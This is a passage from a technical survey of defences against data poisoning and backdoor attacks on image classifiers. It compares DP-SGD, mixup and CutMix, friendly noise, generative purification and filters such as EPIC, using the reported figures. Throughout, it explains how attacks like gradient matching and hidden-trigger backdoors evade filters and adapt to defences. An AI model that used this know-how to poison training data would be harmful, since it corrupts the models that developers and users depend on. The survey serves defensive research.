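Hong and colleagues first tested attacks that try to make a model worse on all inputs. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish dresses from coats, using 10,800 clean pictures and up to 40% as many poisoned ones. When the poisons had random wrong labels, the model lost 2.8% of its clean accuracy. Clipping reduced this drop to 1.1%, and adding noise did not reduce it further.

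DP-SGD did little against a stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues. The model lost 17.8% of its accuracy without a defence and 21.7% with a clipping norm of 2. Neither looser clipping nor added noise helped. The attack's 4,320 poisons were copies of three pictures, and 3,970 of them showed the same coat. Identical copies push the model in the same direction, so their combined effect is still large after each one is clipped. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, and a simple search for duplicates would find it.

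#### One poison

The next test used the feature-collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues. The victim model first trained on clean data, then continued training on the same data plus one poison. For each of 100 targets, the attacker tried up to 100 poisons, and the attack counted as successful if any of them made the model misclassify the target at any point in retraining.

On shopping records sorted into 100 types of customer, clipping reduced the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than 10% of its accuracy. On clothing pictures, clipping left the attack with a 1.3% success rate, and the model lost 4% of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Adding moderate noise kept the success rate at 21% and, surprisingly, cut the accuracy loss to 15%.

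Hong and colleagues also tracked one attack that succeeded against ordinary training and failed against DP-SGD. The poison's gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as the clean gradients under ordinary training and 1.1 times as long under DP-SGD, as expected from gradient shaping.

#### Many poisons

Clipping alone did not stop an attacker who could add more poisons. On the shopping records, about 95% or more of the attacks succeeded at every clipping norm tested. The strictest useful clipping only raised the average number of poisons an attack needed from 1.1 to 5.4. When an attacker adds many poisons, a batch can contain several of them, and their clipped gradients add up.

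Enough noise stopped most of these attacks, but it also made the models much less accurate. The poisoning success rate fell to 7% for the linear classifier, which lost 75% of its accuracy, and to zero for a small neural network, which lost 61%.

A developer may be able to use DP-SGD for only part of the training. The table shows Hong and colleagues' results on the shopping records when they used it either for the first, clean training or for retraining on the poisoned data.

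| First training | Retraining | Success with one poison | Success with many poisons | Average poisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 47% | 100% | 1.8 |
| Ordinary | DP | 18% | 62% | 2.5 |
| DP | Ordinary | 17% | 100% | 3.5 |

Private training on clean data made the model harder to poison later, even when the retraining was not private. A company that releases a model for others to adapt could therefore give them some protection by training it with DP-SGD.

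### Tests against backdoors

*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) studied patch backdoors in MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker put a 4×4 patch on half of the images in one class and relabelled them as another class. For CIFAR-10, the victim trained only a new classification head on a network pretrained on ImageNet. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 91.2% and the backdoor worked 98.1% of the time.

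More noise in DP-SGD reduced both numbers, but how much each fell depended on the optimiser and learning rate. The effect of the clipping norm was irregular. With a low learning rate, high noise and strict clipping, the backdoor could survive better, perhaps because the network learned the repeated patch but little about the varied clean images. Razmi and colleagues think such differences in settings explain why earlier studies disagreed about DP-SGD.

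DP-SGD's effectiveness depended heavily on the number of poisons. At ε = 1, it almost completely stopped the backdoor when the attacker poisoned at most 10% of the chosen class, which is 500 images in CIFAR-10. Razmi and colleagues found that ε = 2 was the weakest privacy setting that kept the backdoor's success at 1% or less at this level of poisoning, with 88.7% clean accuracy.

This is a good result for the defender, who lost only about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy and got far more protection than the privacy guarantee provides against 500 poisons. However, the undefended success rate of 98.1% is for an attack with five times as many poisons, so it does not show how much DP-SGD reduced the smaller attack's success rate. The defender's task was also easier than it would have been when training from scratch, because the network's other layers had never trained on the poisons.

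Two other methods did about as well. One of them, ALIBI, adds noise only to the labels, so it protects only their privacy. It stopped the same backdoor and reached 89.5% accuracy at ε = 2. Noisy labels weaken the link between the patch and the attacker's wrong label, so ALIBI may help less against clean-label attacks.

PATE trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, and their votes label the examples for a final model. It resisted backdoors best without privacy noise, when it discarded images on which too few teachers agreed. In the 10% test, this version reached 85.0% accuracy. Its protection comes from splitting the data and voting, so a defence can limit the influence of poisons without being differentially private.

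### Guarantees for single predictions

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses DP-SGD to prove that an attacker could not have changed a particular prediction. The defender trains many models on the same data with fresh noise each time and uses the label that most of them predict.

Suppose 99% of the models classify an image correctly, and ignore δ. At ε = 1, changing one training example can raise the share of wrong answers from 1% to at most 2.7%, and changing three can raise it to at most 20%. The correct label is therefore guaranteed to remain the majority after three changes, but not after four, which could raise the share of wrong answers to 55%.

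The method improves on this simple calculation by finding the smallest valid δ for every ε instead of relying on one (ε, δ) pair. It also calculates the effect of m changes directly, treating each mix of additions and removals separately. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method guaranteed more correct predictions than an earlier analysis of DP-SGD.

If the defender adds noise to the test image, the guarantee also covers backdoor attacks that change some training examples and slightly alter the test image. It holds only while the total size of that alteration stays within a limit, which a clearly visible patch could easily exceed. The defender also has to train many models to estimate the vote shares, and stronger guarantees can reduce accuracy.

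### How accurate private training is now

Private training from scratch is still much less accurate than ordinary training. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) still uses Google DeepMind's 2022 results as the best for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. Those results raised the record accuracy at ε = 8 from 71.7% to 81.4%, while ordinary training reaches about 92% to 94%. On ImageNet, *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) gives 32.4% for DP-SGD from scratch at ε = 8, and 39.2% for the best private method.

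Accuracy is far higher when the network has been pretrained on public data without differential privacy. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 for a network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Starting point | ε | Clean accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | From scratch | 1 | 56.4% | *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* |
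| CIFAR-10 | From scratch | 8 | 81.4% | Google DeepMind |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained on ImageNet | 1 | 94.7% | Mokhtari and colleagues |
| ImageNet | From scratch | 8 | 39.2% | *DP-MicroAdam* |
| ImageNet | Trained on an internal dataset | 8 | 86.7% | Google DeepMind |

When a network is pre-trained, the guarantee covers only the data used in the later, private stage of training, so an attacker can avoid it entirely by poisoning the pre-training data. Some of the networks that Mokhtari and colleagues tested had been pre-trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion images from the web, which is the kind of data an outsider can poison.

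*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* protects the training inputs but not their labels. Its method reaches 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD. This weaker privacy could in principle still limit clean-label attacks, which change only the images, but it would not cover an attacker who also changes labels.

The gains on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other kinds of data. The 2022 record relied on several techniques, including large batches and training on many altered copies of each image, which together raised accuracy on held-out images from 50.8% to 79.7%. Mokhtari and colleagues got mixed results when they tried the same techniques on medical images. They measured performance by AUC, on which guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%. On chest X-rays, a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 78.5% with ε =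 1 and 87.6% without privacy. On retinal photographs, the scores were about 70% and 84%.

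## Weakening poisons with data augmentation

DP-SGD limits a poison's effect after the network has computed its gradient, whereas data augmentation changes each image before the network trains on it. Many developers already augment their images to improve accuracy, so using augmentation as a defence might reduce accuracy very little. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) argue in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks without an Accuracy Tradeoff* that it doesn't reduce accuracy at all.

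### Smoothing the boundary around the target

Borgnia and colleagues compare targeted poisoning to gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw an electoral district to capture particular voters. Poisoning changes the network's decision boundary so that a small, irregular "frog" region contains the target airplane image, while the network still classifies the images around it as airplanes.

Training on mixtures of images should make it harder for the network to learn a pocket of "frog" surrounded by airplanes. If a blend of 70% airplane and 30% frog is labelled in those proportions, the network's predictions must change gradually along the line between the two images, and a sudden switch to "frog" among airplanes would break that pattern. Mixing also dilutes the poisons, because most of the images they are mixed with are clean.

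Borgnia and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, not the shape of the boundary, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

### Mixup, cutout, CutMix and MaxUp

Mixup averages k images and their labels. With each label $y_i$ written as a list of class probabilities, and weights $\lambda_i$ that are never negative and add up to 1, the network trains on

$$\hat x=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i y_i .$$

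Two-way mixup uses two images and four-way mixup uses four. The weights can be random or all equal to 1/k.

Cutout blacks out a randomly placed box and keeps the label. CutMix fills the box with the same part of a second image, and mixes the labels according to area. Let M be a mask that is 0 inside the box and 1 elsewhere, and let ⊙ stand for multiplying pixel by pixel. Cutout trains on $M\odot x_1$ with the label $y_1$, and CutMix trains on

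$$\hat x=M\odot x_1+(1-M)\odot x_2,\qquad \hat y=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2 .$$

CutMix draws λ at random between 0 and 1 and makes each side of the box $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times as long as the matching side of the image. The box therefore covers a fraction 1−λ of the image, unless it extends past the edge.

MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image, $\hat x_{i,1},\dots,\hat x_{i,r}$, and trains on whichever has the highest loss:

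$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{j}\ L\big(F(\hat x_{i,j},\theta),y_i\big).$$

MaxUp-cutout, the version that Borgnia and colleagues tested, chooses among four cutouts.

In this example, a poisoned truck image and a clean deer image are each 32 by 32 pixels, and λ = 0.75. At one pixel, the truck image has a value of 200, of which the attacker added 16, and the deer image has a value of 100. The box is 16 by 16 pixels.

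| Augmentation | Value of the pixel | Attacker's change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 16 | Truck |
| Mixup | 175 | 12 | 75% truck, 25% deer |
| Cutout | 200 outside the box, 0 inside | 16 outside, none inside | Truck |
| CutMix | 200 outside the box, 100 inside | 16 outside, none inside | 75% truck, 25% deer |

Four-way mixup with equal weights and three clean images would reduce the attacker's change to 4. If four cutouts of the truck have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, MaxUp-cutout trains the network on the one with the highest loss, 0.9.

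### Why CutMix breaks patch triggers

If the truck image contains a small trigger patch, mixup fades the patch to 75% of its strength but keeps its shape, and the label is also 75% truck. The patch's strength still matches the proportion of "truck" in the label, so the network can learn to link the two and the backdoor can survive.

CutMix breaks this link. If the patch is in the middle of the picture, a 16-by-16 box covers it completely about 14% of the time, cuts it about 25% of the time and misses it otherwise. When the box covers it, the label is still 75% truck but the patch is gone, so the network has to learn what a truck looks like. CutMix can also paste an 8-by-8 piece of the truck that contains the patch into the deer, and the patch then appears at full strength in an image whose label is only 6% truck.

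Borgnia and colleagues tested this in their follow-up paper, *DP-InstaHide*. They put a random 4×4 patch on CIFAR-10 training images from one class, left the labels correct, and then put the same patch on test images from another class. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Augmentation | Success, 10% of the class poisoned | Clean accuracy | Success, whole class poisoned | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
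| None | 45.6% | 94.3% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Two-way mixup | 23.9% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 95.1% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

When every image in the class carries the patch, the undefended network loses more than nine points of clean accuracy. One class in ten accounts for only about ten points, so the network has probably learned little about the class except the patch. CutMix restores almost all of the lost accuracy. It also did best in the first paper's version of the test, which had only four runs, but the attack success rates there were higher, at 23% and 36%.

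CutMix also weakens backdoors whose patch looks like part of a photograph. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues put a 4×4 patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. CutMix reduced the backdoor's success rate from 70% to 26% with a noisy checkerboard patch, and from 80% to 26% with a Firefox logo. Pasting patches of random noise into the training images worked about as well against the checkerboard, but the logo backdoor still succeeded 66% of the time.

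Triggers that do not sit in one visible spot are harder to disrupt. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) reports that mixup and CutMix, as parts of a larger defence, did well against simple triggers but less well against stealthier ones. The hidden-trigger attack *Sleeper Agent* puts no patch in the training set, so CutMix has no patch to disrupt. In one comparison, strong augmentation reduced the attack's success rate only from 83% to 70%.

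### Results against gradient matching

Gradient matching also uses no trigger, and it spreads its changes over the whole image. Borgnia and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs. They poisoned up to 1% of the training images and changed each pixel value by at most 16. In the adaptive attack, the attacker first trains a network with the same augmentation as the victim, then uses that network to make the poisons.

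| Augmentation | Success, unprepared attacker | Success, adaptive attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond crops and flips | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Two-way mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.64% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| MaxUp-cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

Four-way mixup and MaxUp-cutout almost stop an attacker who does not know about them. Against an adaptive attacker, only MaxUp-cutout still gives strong protection. Borgnia and colleagues attribute this to training on the augmented copy with the highest loss, which penalises steep changes in the loss and so smooths the decision boundary.

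CutMix appears to do better against the adaptive attack than against the basic one. One suggested explanation is that an attacker cannot know in advance where the box will fall, whereas mixup always leaves the attacker's entire change in the picture. But a 15-point gap could easily arise by chance in 20 runs. An attacker who knows about CutMix could also use the basic poisons, so 75% is the safer estimate of its success rate.

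Some of the figures may come from even fewer runs. *DP-InstaHide* repeats the results and gives the adaptive rate for two-way mixup as 72.73%. Twenty runs with one network each cannot produce that rate, but eight successes in 11 runs would.

#### The claim of no accuracy tradeoff

The claim of no accuracy tradeoff in the first paper's title holds for two-way mixup, cutout and CutMix, which each lose about half a point of clean accuracy. However, the adaptive attack still works at least 60% of the time against these three augmentations. The two strongest defences, four-way mixup and MaxUp-cutout, lose 4.6 and 6.0 points, raising the error rate on ordinary images from 7.9% to 12.6% and 14.0% respectively. In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia and colleagues describe the tradeoff as small rather than absent.

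The claim is much better supported for patch backdoors, where CutMix stopped most attacks and raised clean accuracy. Longer training might recover some of the accuracy lost with four-way mixup and MaxUp, since networks usually need more passes to fit heavily altered images, but it also helps the gradient matching attack.

#### Other data and other attacks

On ImageNet, two-way mixup reduced gradient matching's success from 90% to 50%, and four-way mixup reduced it to 30%. With ten trials for each, the difference between 90% and 30% is clear, but the difference between the two kinds of mixup could be chance. Borgnia and colleagues do not give clean accuracy for this test or say whether the attacker adapted to the defence. They put the budget at 0.01% "as in the original work", which may be a misprint, because the ImageNet experiments in *Witches' Brew* used at least 0.05%.

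Mixup and CutMix each cut the success rate of feature collision attacks from 80% to 5%. Convex polytope attacks were much harder to stop. Their success rate fell from 95% to 70% with mixup and to 50% with CutMix. Borgnia and colleagues think that surrounding the target with poisons makes these attacks less sensitive to changes in any one poison.

### Adding noise for a privacy guarantee

*DP-InstaHide* also offers a theoretical reason for mixing images. An earlier method, InstaHide, tried to make training images private by mixing them and multiplying the result by a random mask, but other researchers soon broke it. Borgnia and colleagues replaced the mask with Laplace noise, which is common in differential privacy, and proved a privacy guarantee for the result.

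The defender averages k images with equal weights and adds Laplace noise of scale s to every pixel. If the training set has n images and the defender produces T mixtures, the procedure is (ε, 0)-differentially private with

$$\varepsilon=T\,\log\!\Big(1-\frac kn+\frac kn\,e^{1/(ks)}\Big)\ \le\ \frac{T}{ks}.$$

The proof compares the mixtures that the defender could produce with and without one particular image. A mixture leaves that image out with probability 1−k/n, and the image then has no effect on the mixture's distribution. Otherwise the image shifts the average by at most 1/k, and the noise keeps any result from becoming more than $e^{1/(ks)}$ times as likely. Combining the two cases gives the expression in brackets. Its logarithm is the ε for one mixture, and the total for T mixtures is T times that.

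Under the simpler bound on the right, mixing k images makes the guarantee k times stronger than adding noise alone, and it improves even faster with k under the exact formula. The table uses n = T = 50,000, as Borgnia and colleagues do for CIFAR-10, and s = 16/255, a noise level they tested on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

| Images in each mixture, k | ε from the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | 256,000 |
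| 2 | 5,500 |
| 4 | 211 |

An ε of 211 is useless as a guarantee, since even ε = 8 places almost no limit on what one poison can do. And 211 is far too low for real images. The theorem assumes that the pixel differences between any two images add up to at most 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the differences can add up to 3,072. A defender could scale down the pixel values to satisfy the assumption, but this would reduce the noise by the same factor. For k = 4, ε then comes to about 610 million.

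Counting only changes within a pixel bound of 16 lowers this figure to about 38 million. Both figures cover a single pass over the data, and the networks in these tests trained for 40 passes.

The guarantee therefore places no limit on an attacker at the noise levels in these experiments, but it does suggest that more mixing and more noise should both help. The measured success of adaptive gradient matching did fall as mixing and noise increased, and Borgnia and colleagues found that the theory predicted this surprisingly well. Noise also strengthened CutMix and MaxUp, which the theorem does not cover. Laplace noise of scale 16/255 combined with MaxUp stopped the adaptive attack completely.

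### Training against the defender's own poisons

In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues treat augmentation as a mild form of a stronger defence: attacking the network during training. They split each batch at random into two groups, with about three quarters of the images in the first. They assign wrong labels to the second group, which serves as stand-in targets, and alter the first group with five steps of gradient matching. They then train the network on both groups with the correct labels.

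This procedure becomes mixup if the defender's attack only overlays a faint copy of the target on each poison, and cutout if the attack pastes a grey square.

The full defence reduced the success rate of adaptive gradient matching from 90% to 0%, with no successes in 20 trials, although a true success rate of 14% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. The attacker had retrained its network with the same defence, and this retraining was the most effective adaptation that Geiping and colleagues found. Also running the defence while making the poisons weakened the attack, because the extra changes made the poisons too hard to optimise.

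### Friendly Noise

Random noise strong enough to disrupt the poisons can also harm accuracy. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) proposes putting most of the noise where it has little effect on the network's predictions.

Liu and colleagues' method starts from a weakness in gradient matching. Small changes to an image's pixels can change its gradient a lot only where the loss is unusually steep, so the attacker has to find such a spot. Liu and colleagues plotted the loss around effective poisons and found sharp peaks. A further small change to the image can move it off the peak, and its gradient then no longer matches the target's.

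The defender first trains for five passes with random noise, so that the network has roughly learned the classes but the attack has not yet succeeded. For each image, the defender then looks for the largest change $\nu$ that hardly affects the network's output:

$$\nu_i=\arg\min_{\|\nu\|_\infty\le 16/255}\ D_{KL}\big(F(x_i+\nu,\theta)\,\|\,F(x_i,\theta)\big)-\gamma\,\|\nu\|_2 .$$

The first term measures how much the predicted probabilities change, and the second rewards larger noise. γ sets the balance between them. This "friendly" noise stays fixed for the rest of training. The defender also adds fresh random noise to every image at every pass.

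On CIFAR-10, the combination reduced gradient matching's success from 75% to zero in 20 trials, with a pixel bound of 16 and 80 passes. Clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%. Friendly noise made with AlexNet, a much older architecture, gave almost the same result on a ResNet-18, so the defender can make the noise with a different network from the one they want to protect.

The optimised "friendly" noise may matter less than the defence's name suggests. When Liu and colleagues used only random noise, drawn uniformly from a range twice as wide, the attack also never succeeded and clean accuracy was 91.6%. The optimised noise did help when the random noise was Gaussian or took only two values, since those kinds of noise alone reduced accuracy to about 89%.

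The method was also less effective when the victim retrained only the last layer. Feature collision attacks still succeeded 30% of the time and bullseye polytope attacks 35%. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 79%.

An attacker can prepare for a randomised defence without considering every possible combination. Four-way mixup has far too many combinations to list, yet preparation raised success against it from 5% to 55%. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that adaptive attacks are impractical because an attacker would have to prepare for too many combinations of random noise. Their one adaptive test used *Sleeper Agent*, not gradient matching, and preparation changed its success from 22% to about 31%, which is within the margin of error.

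### Purifying the images

Newer defences rebuild every training image with a generative model, which has learned what natural images look like and should therefore leave out the attacker's changes. Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, tested two such models. One assigns each image an "energy" E(x), which is low for natural images and tends to be higher for poisons. The defender repeatedly moves the image a small step a towards lower energy and adds some Gaussian noise z:

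$$x\ \leftarrow\ x-a\,\nabla_x E(x)+\sqrt{2a}\,z .$$

After about 150 steps, a poisoned image is closer to its original clean version than to the poisoned version it started as. The other model is a diffusion model, which adds some noise to the image and then removes the noise.

*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the many small steps with a single pass through a network that rebuilds each image from a limited set of vectors. An encoder turns the image into an 8×8 grid of vectors and swaps each one for the nearest of 512 standard vectors. A decoder rebuilds the picture from these. The attacker's small changes have little effect on which standard vectors the encoder picks, so most of them disappear. The defender can train this network on the poisoned dataset itself, and also passes test images through it.

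The table shows results against gradient matching when the victim trained from scratch.

| Defence | Success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Success, Tiny ImageNet | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94.8% | 26% | 65.2% |
| Friendly Noise | 0% | 91.2% | 2% | 42.7% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 90.0% | 10% | 60.0% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1% | 93.0% | 2% | 63.3% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% | 90.9% | 0% | 50.5% |
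| PureVQ-GAN | 0% | 92.8% | not tested | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, every method almost eliminates the attack, even JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. The methods differ mainly in accuracy, and the differences are clearer on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Friendly Noise loses more than 22 percentage points of accuracy there, while the energy-based model loses about two.

These attacks were fairly weak even without a defence. Their 44% success rate was about half the rate in Borgnia and colleagues' tests. Han and colleagues also found much higher success rates without a defence, but did not test augmentation or purification.

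None of the purification results in the table comes from an adaptive attack, and such an attack could change the results considerably. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) describes a similar defence that also defeated existing attacks, and concludes that those attacks do not yet make full use of a pixel bound of 16.

Attacks on test images give another reason for caution. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies attackers who alter the images that an AI agent sees while it works. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy under attack was 40% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8% when the attacker did. With Gaussian noise, the figures were 40% and 12%. Poisoning is harder to adapt to a defence, because the attacker has to anticipate a whole training run, but four-way mixup also looked almost unbeatable until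 the attacker prepared for it.

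## Whether gradient-matching poisons stand out from clean data

Gradient-matching poisons mostly do not stand out from clean data when the victim trains from scratch, at least in the feature space that spectral signatures, activation clustering and deep k-NN examine. They are easier to find in gradient space, in transfer learning, or when the defender already has a few of them. Filter defences have to find the poisons, whereas data augmentation and DP-SGD can weaken them without identifying them.

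### Why the three filters find so little

Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify a particular photograph of a deer as a truck. The poisons are 500 correctly labelled photographs of trucks with slightly altered pixels. The attacker chooses the alterations for their effect on the training gradient, so the poisons' features need not resemble the deer's. Training also teaches the network to label the poisons "truck", which tends to keep their features close to those of other trucks.

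Spectral signatures works only if the network's average features differ between poisoned and clean images. The altered truck images share no trigger for the network to amplify, so their average features stay close to those of clean images.

Activation clustering works only if the poisons form a group of their own. The altered trucks started as 500 different photographs, and nothing in the attack makes their activations similar. The algorithm still splits the class in two, but it might separate light backgrounds from dark ones, with poisons on both sides. A defender who discarded the smaller group would remove some poisons by chance. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the smaller group held at most 47% of a clean class, and removing the same share of the 500 poisons would leave 265.

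Deep k-NN detects a poison only when most of its neighbours carry a different label, but an altered truck's neighbours are mostly trucks. A larger k does not help, because the extra neighbours are clean trucks that also carry the label "truck". It would help if the extra neighbours were deer, which could outvote the poisons.

Geiping and colleagues looked for these differences in a victim network trained on poisoned CIFAR-10. They measured how far each image lay from the centre of its class and from the target. The poisons' distances were distributed like those of the clean images, and the poisons did not cluster around the target.

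The poisons are not completely hidden, however. Han and colleagues ran deep k-NN on gradient-matching poisons with k = 5,000, the class size. With a pixel bound of 16, the filter flagged 39 of 500 poisons and about 186 of 49,500 clean images. It flagged poisons at about 20 times the rate of clean images but still missed 92% of the poisons.

### The outlier test

Geiping and colleagues also tested a general outlier filter, in six runs on CIFAR-10 with a pixel bound of 16. They poisoned 4% of the training set, which was 2,000 of the 5,000 images in the attacked class. The table compares the average number of poisons the filter removed with the number random removal would catch.

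| Share of the class removed | Poisons removed by the filter | Poisons removed by chance | Poisons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 200 | 1,752 |
| 20% | 467 | 400 | 1,533 |

After the larger removal, poisons still made up about 3% of the whole training set. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with a 1% budget and 95% of the time with a 4% budget, so having fewer poisons at this level lowers the success rate only slightly.

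Removing more of the class would not solve the problem. If the filter kept finding poisons at the same rate, the defender would have to discard about 3,200 of the 5,000 images to get down to 500 poisons, which is still enough for the attack to work.

The test was unusually hard for the filter because poisons that make up 40% of a class shift the class average towards themselves, so they look less like outliers. A filter might do better at the more usual 10%. The test also did not use any of the three named filters, although the deep k-NN results at 10% support the same conclusion.

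### Removing data at random

A filter that does no better than chance in effect removes data at random, and gradient matching can still work after a lot of data is removed this way. Geiping and colleagues give the example of an attacker who posts 1,000 poisoned images on social media and a victim who scrapes only 300 of them. To imitate this, they removed a random part of a poisoned ImageNet before the victim trained on it. In a second version, the attacker also had only a random part of the data when training the network used to make the poisons.

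| Data missing | 70% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|
| From the victim's training set only | 60% success | 100% success |
| From the attacker's and the victim's | 60% success | 80% success |

Each of the four figures comes from five runs, so the differences between them could be due to chance. All four show that the attack can succeed even when some poisons do not reach the victim.

Random removal removes both clean and poisoned images, so the poisons' share of the training set stays the same. These results therefore do not show that the attack would still work if a filter removed 70% of the poisons and kept the clean data.

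### Looking for isolated gradients

The best argument for filters is that defenders have been applying them in the wrong space. Yang and colleagues argue that a defender should look at gradients, and needs to catch only the "effective poisons", the roughly 8% that cause most of the attack's effect.

Each effective poison starts from a different photograph, and its gradient moves towards the target's during training. The gradients take different paths, so they end up far from the rest of their class and from one another. They can still match the target's gradient well overall, because only their sum has to point in the same direction. In the two-dimensional example of gradient matching, images A and B helped to produce a perfect match even though their gradients were about 143 degrees apart.

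The method, called EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), removes isolated images while the network trains:

1. Train on all the data for 10 to 30 passes, so that the gradients have time to separate.
2. For each image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer. This is much shorter than the full gradient but captures most of the variation in gradient length.
3. In each class, choose a set of representative images, called medoids, equal to 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.
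4. Assign every image to the medoid in its class with the most similar gradient.
5. Drop every medoid to which no other image belongs.
6. Train on the remaining images for a few more passes, then repeat from step 2.

With $g_i$ for the gradient of image i, V for the images in a class and s for the number of medoids, the third step looks for the set S that minimises

$$\sum_{i\in V}\ \min_{j\in S}\ \|g_i-g_j\|_2,\qquad |S|\le s .$$

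Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so EPIC builds it greedily, each time adding the image that reduces the total distance most.

For example, suppose each gradient is a single number and a class has seven images with gradients of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 7.0. With three medoids, the best choice is 1.1, 3.1 and 7.0. The first two each represent three images, but 7.0 represents only itself, so EPIC drops that image.

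Simpler signals do not work as well. When Yang and colleagues dropped the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, they lost more clean data and failed to remove the effective poisons.

They also prove that EPIC does not disturb training too much. Let η be the learning rate, G an upper limit on the length of the training gradient, and r the most that dropping images changes that length. If the squared length of the gradient is always at least 2μ times the loss, then after t steps

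$$L(\theta_t)\ \le\ (1-\eta\mu)^t L(\theta_0)+\frac{2rG-r^2}{2\mu}.$$

The first term shrinks as training continues, while the second remains but is small when the dropped images contribute little to the gradient. This limits only the training loss and doesn't guarantee accuracy on new images or the removal of any poison.

#### Results

Yang and colleagues tested EPIC against gradient matching on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget.

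| Test | Medoids | Poison success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel bound 8, 200 passes | No defence | 45% | 95.0% |
| | 10% | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| | 20% | 1.0% | 89.7% |
| | 30% | 0.7% | 87.1% |
| Pixel bound 16, 40 passes | No defence | 90% | 92.0% |
| | 10% | 10% | 91.2% |
| | 20% | 0% | 89.1% |

These results are strong, particularly with 10% medoids. Using more medoids isolates more images, many of them clean. EPIC also reduced the success rate of the hidden-trigger attack *Sleeper Agent* from 79% to 12%.

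The retest by Han and colleagues produced less favourable results. The table shows their averages over 20 poisoned datasets, with 500 gradient-matching poisons and a pixel bound of 16. Meta-Sift, a method designed to select a clean subset of the data, discarded the 1,000 images it ranked lowest in this test.

| Filter | Images removed | Poisons among them | Poisons expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
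| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 2 |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 10 |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 202 |

EPIC discarded 40% of the training set but only 12% of the poisons, so the poisons' share of the remaining data rose from 1% to about 1.5%. Deleting the same number of images at random would have removed about 40% of the poisons on average.

Yet EPIC's removal of 60 poisons is roughly what Yang and colleagues' account predicts. They found that ineffective poisons fall into larger groups within their class, and EPIC keeps examples in larger groups. If 8% of the 500 poisons are effective, EPIC had about 40 to find. In transfer learning, Yang and colleagues estimate that around 90% of poisons are effective, and Han and colleagues found that EPIC removed between 374 and 481 of 500 feature-collision or bullseye-polytope poisons.

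The counts fit, but Han and colleagues did not check whether the 60 poisons included the effective ones. Their attack success rates do not show this either, because they may have trained the defended networks differently from the undefended ones. Clean accuracy fell by about five points even when deep k-NN removed only about 200 images.

#### How an attacker might respond

Yang and colleagues discuss attacks designed against EPIC but do not test any. An attacker would have to make effective poisons with similar gradients, so that none is isolated. If the example above had an eighth image with a gradient of 7.1, that image would be assigned to the medoid at 7.0, and EPIC would keep both.

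Yang and colleagues argue that keeping poisons' gradients similar throughout training would take too much computation, and that starting from similar photographs would not be enough. They leave open whether a better choice of photographs could work. An attacker who can add images to the training set, not just alter existing ones, might upload two nearly identical copies of each poison. The defender could look for duplicates, but that would be an additional defence.

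### Poisons are easier to find in transfer learning

Gradient matching loses much of its cover when the victim trains only the last layer. As Yang and colleagues point out, the gradient of that layer is proportional to the image's features. With two classes, an image x contributes a gradient of

$$-(1-q)\,f(x),$$

where f(x) is its feature vector and q is the probability that the network gives to the image's label. For the poison gradients to add up to a vector in the target's direction, a weighted sum of the poisons' features has to point in the same direction as the target's features. This is close to the condition behind the convex polytope attack. Matching gradients then means moving features towards the target, which gives a filter something to detect.

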